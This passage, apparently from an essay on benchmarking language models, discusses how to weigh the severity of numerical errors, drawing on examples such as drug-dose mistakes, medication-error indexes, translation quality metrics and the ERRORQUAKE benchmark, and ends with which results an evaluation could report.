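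| Drug | Safe maximum | Answer | Log error | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levobupivacaine | 9 mL | 10 mL (Copilot) | 0.05 | No |
| Ropivacaine | 29 mL | 48 mL (ChatGPT) | 0.22 | No |
| Ropivacaine | 29 mL | 16 mL (Copilot) | −0.26 | Yes |
| Ropivacaine | 123.75 mg | 33.75 mg (Copilot) | −0.56 | Yes |

The largest error keeps the patient below the toxic range, though the dose may be too small to stop the pain, while the smallest error puts the dose over the limit. ChatGPT's dose was over the limit in nine of the ten cases. Many of its errors may come from using the wrong dosing rule rather than from numerical slips, but any score for safe doses still has to account for whether the dose is too high or too low.

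Log error is the same size for a tenfold overdose and a tenfold underdose. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) puts the overdose in S3, the highest of its four levels of potential harm, and the underdose one level lower. Clinicians have not reviewed these levels.

For some drugs, too little can be as dangerous as too much. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* examined error reports from a newborn intensive care unit. Of six decimal errors, five made an infusion ten times too fast and one ten times too slow. In one case, staff set a pump to deliver norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, at 0.3 mL per hour instead of 0.03. Infusing it ten times too slowly could leave a baby's blood pressure dangerously low.

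Log error can miss a wrong sign completely. Suppose a doctor should reduce a daily dose of 20 mg by 5 mg, but a model writes +5 instead of −5. The error shows up only in the new dose, which is 25 mg instead of 15 mg, a log error of 0.22. It is therefore better to measure the error in the quantity someone will act on. A missing minus sign can also be harmless, as in "a cash outflow of $13.5 million", where "outflow" supplies the sign.

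Large errors may do less damage than their size suggests because people notice them. In the earlier test of altered passages, people spotted most numbers that were 1,000 times too large. Suppose readers catch four of Model B's five errors and none of Model A's. With a weight of 25 for a thousandfold error, B's expected harm falls from 125 points to 25, and B becomes the better model.

Hospital records give some idea of how often people catch such errors. Patient Safety Solutions' *10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2012) summarises a study of 252 tenfold errors that staff at a children's hospital reported over five years. Staff caught the vast majority before they reached a patient, and 22 caused harm. Almost 30% would have been underdoses. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number of errors may be higher. People may also check a chatbot's answer less carefully than hospital staff check a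 prescription.

### Grading by consequence

Hospitals can already grade medication errors by outcome with the nine-category index published by the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022).

| Category | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A | No error, but circumstances that could cause one |
| B | The error did not reach the patient |
| C | It reached the patient but did no harm |
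| D | The patient needed monitoring or treatment to rule out or prevent harm |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that led to or prolonged a hospital stay |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive |
| I | Death |

Categories E to G and I require only that the error may have contributed to the outcome. The category doesn't depend on the size of the error, so a tenfold overdose belongs in category B if a pharmacist stops it and in category I if it kills the patient.

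A test of a language model usually involves no real patients, so evaluators have to judge what could have happened. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* does this with fixed rules that are based partly on the index and take the patient's condition into account. For example, failing to replace magnesium falls in the highest severity level if the patient's magnesium is below 1.0 mg/dL.

The NCC MERP index ranks outcomes but gives them no weights, so it doesn't show how many cases of temporary harm are as bad as one death. For this reason, Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, doesn't add up severity scores within an answer, but gives each answer the score of its most severe problem, from 0 to 5. But Doshi averages these scores across a model's answers, which treats the steps between levels as equal.

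Another option is to count the worst errors separately. *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care*, published in May 2026, compared two versions of a dosing model for tacrolimus, a drug that prevents transplant rejection. Calculation and dosing errors fell from 225 to 112. Sentinel errors, the hospital term for the most serious kind, fell from 40 to 3. A single total would not show that the most serious errors fell proportionally more.

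Translators do use weights. Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, is a widely used system for marking translations. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe its four usual severity levels:

- **Neutral (0 points):** a preference, or an error that isn't the translator's fault
- **Minor (1 point):** an error with limited impact on the text's use
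- **Major (5 points):** an error that seriously affects its meaning or use
- **Critical (25 points):** an error that makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious harm

The evaluator multiplies the number of errors at each severity level by the points for that level, and can give more weight to some types of error, such as inaccuracy. The evaluator then divides the total by the number of words. In one example, a text passes with up to 10 points per 1,000 words, which allows ten minor errors or two major ones.

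The default weights are a convention. Lommel and colleagues say that weights should rise steeply with severity, but users can choose their own. The European Parliament's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024) uses 50 points for a minor error, 150 for a major one and 1,500 for a critical one. A major error therefore counts as much as 3 minor ones instead of the default 5, and a critical error as much as 30 instead of 25.

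For Models A and B, the severity level assigned to the errors matters more than which of the two weighting systems is used. If A's errors are minor, B does worse under both systems when its errors are critical, but A does worse under both when B's errors are only major.

Many systems for grading translations fail a text for a single critical error. That makes sense for one contract or leaflet, but it is a poor rule for comparing models because the result depends on the length of the test. A model that makes one critical error in every 10,000 answers would pass a test of 1,000 answers about 90% of the time, but a test of 50,000 answers less than 1% of the time.

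Raising the error limit in proportion to a text's length has problems too. A large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that one major error might be enough to fail a one-page text, but that a seven-page text should fail after three or four, not seven. Readers become more alert to errors as they find more of them.

### Do equal error rates hide different severity?

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, June 2026) tests whether models that make equally many errors also make equally serious ones. Wang tested 21 open models on the benchmark, which has 10,000 questions in eight fields, including law, biology and finance. Other language models graded each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A wrong middle name scores 1, a wrong central claim scores 3, and a largely invented answer scores 4.

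Wang summarised each model's errors with a formula from the study of earthquakes:

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

N is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. If b is 1, N falls tenfold with each extra point of severity. A smaller b means severe errors are more common relative to mild ones.

With what Wang calls human-consensus scores, 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of b. With scores from model judges, 31 pairs did. The smaller figure is safer, because the expert ratings that Wang describes in detail cover only 519 answers from 15 models, enough for only 105 pairs.

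Wang's clearest example compares DeepSeek V3.2 and Ministral 14B, which both got 58.6% of the questions wrong. DeepSeek's lower b (0.655, against 1.122 for Ministral) implies that it should make severe errors more often, but the counts don't support this. The table gives errors per million questions, estimated from about 4,000 answers by each model.

| Severity | DeepSeek V3.2 | Ministral 14B |
|---|---|---|
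| 2.5 or more | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3 or more | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 or more | 501 | 752 |

The problem is that b depends on which errors the formula covers, and Wang chose a separate cutoff for each model. In the full results, DeepSeek's b is based on all its errors, while Ministral's is based only on those with a severity of at least 2.5. When Wang included all of Ministral's errors, the model's b fell to 0.534, below DeepSeek's.

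Counting the severe errors gives better evidence for the main claim. In 58 pairs with similar error rates, the models differed significantly in how often they made errors of severity 3 or more. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next 80B were wrong on 60.7% and 59.2% of questions, but Llama made three times as many of these major errors. Wang says such models can differ by an order of magnitude, but in the published counts, the largest ratio of major errors between models within five points of each other is about 3.5.

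The link between model size and severity is much less certain. With Wang's separate cutoff for each model, larger models had relatively more severe errors (the correlation between size and b was −0.56). With a single cutoff of 1.5 for all models, the correlation reversed to +0.84.

The formula also predicted rare errors poorly. Wang fitted it to the easy questions and used it to predict the number of major errors on the hard ones. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models and within a factor of 1.5 of the true count for only four. A test on easy arithmetic may similarly underestimate the number of severe errors in harder work.

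*ERRORQUAKE* covers errors of all kinds, and many of its most severe ones are inventions, such as nonexistent court cases, so it doesn't show whether numerical slips follow the same pattern. The model judges also made mistakes with numbers. Wang had an expert check 340 answers that the judges had rated 2 for severity, and about a third deserved 0 or 0.5. One common reason was that a correct answer had been rounded differently from the reference.

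### The case for plain error rates

A plain error rate is easy to understand and recalculate, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how bad an error is. A hospital and a bank would choose different severity weights, and a company could choose weights that favour its own model.

But an error rate also uses weights, giving every error outside the margin a weight of 1 and every error inside it 0. With a 5% margin, all 50 of Model A's errors get a weight of 0, even if some of them put a lorry over its legal limit. An evaluator can answer the objection by publishing scores for several sets of weights, or the break-even point at which the ranking changes.

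Judges also disagree about severity. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 25 people and four models rated image descriptions in Chinese. Each description contained one error, in a person's age, gender, clothing type or clothing colour. People scored descriptions with a wrong colour 16 points lower out of 100 than those with a wrong age, while GPT-4o scored the two about the same. Only one model, Doubao, ranked the four types of error in the same order as people.

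The people's ranking also differed from the one in an earlier study, so human judgement isn't a fixed standard either. Neither ranking concerns numbers.

Finding an error and judging its severity are partly separate skills. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) tested models as judges of translations. Of all the major errors, GPT-5.4 found 74.7% but rated only 61.3% as major, while Claude Opus 4.6 found 72.2% and rated 56.8% as major. Human experts also underrated major errors. Medical staff face a similar difficulty with the NCC MERP index because some of its categories could seem much the same, according to *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007).

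Numbers are easier to grade than most text because a program can calculate the size of an error and check whether it crosses a limit. A judge then has to assess only the consequences. In Doshi's test, three model judges agreed fairly well on the severity of statements about doses (0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement was only 0.19 and 0.31 for the two categories that required clinical judgement.

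The hardest objection to answer is that severe errors may be too rare to measure. If a model makes none in 1,000 independent answers, the highest error rate p that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence is given by:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is about 0.3%, or 3,000 severe errors in a million answers. In some fields, much lower rates matter. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) classifies a clinical trial's rate of dosing errors as unusually high if it is above 0.01%. Ruling out a rate that high for a model would take about 30,000 answers in a row without a severe error.

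Asking the same questions repeatedly doesn't solve this problem, because a model that skips a conversion once may skip it every time. The Fermi study collected more than 180,000 answers from each of two models, but the answers covered only 529 questions, so the researchers grouped answers by question when they calculated the uncertainty.

A better solution is to test the questions on which severe errors are most likely. Suppose that 2% of users' questions need a unit conversion and that a model gets 5% of those wrong by a factor of 1,000. An ordinary test of 1,000 questions would contain about 20 conversions and one such error. A test of 1,000 conversions would contain about 50 errors, enough to estimate the model's error rate on conversions at between 3.7% and 6.5%. Multiplying by 2% gives a rate of these severe errors across all questions of between 0.07% and 0.13%.

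This estimate is far more precise, but the evaluator has to know how often users need conversions. The estimate also misses severe errors on other questions.

### What an evaluation could publish

An evaluation could report the error rate, the distribution of error sizes and a score that weights errors by their consequences, each with its uncertainty. For Models A and B, the first two would look like this, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

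| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong by any amount | 5.0% (3.7–6.5%) | 0.5% (0.2–1.2%) |
| Wrong by more than 5% | 0% (up to 0.3%) | 0.5% (0.2–1.2%) |
| Wrong by a factor of 10 or more | 0% (up to 0.3%) | 0.5% (0.2–1.2%) |

A fuller version would separate answers that are too high from those that are too low, and count wrong signs and crossed limits separately.

An evaluation that grades errors by their consequences can publish the number at each level as well as a weighted total. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) sorted a system's failures by the harm they could cause if nobody reviewed its advice. It rated 48.3% as harmless, 43.5% as mild, 7.5% as moderate and one failure as potentially severe. The researchers warn that this distribution may reflect the task, because reviews of long-term medication offer fewer chances to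 cause serious harm than emergency prescribing does.

The weighted score is the least certain of the three. With a weight of 25 for a thousandfold error, Model B scores 125 points per 1,000 answers, but its five errors are consistent with a score from about 41 to 291. Model A's 50 errors give it 50 points, with a range of 37 to 65. That range excludes severe errors that A might make but didn't in the test. If A made severe errors at a rate of 0.3%, they would add 75 points and bring its score to 125, the same as B's.
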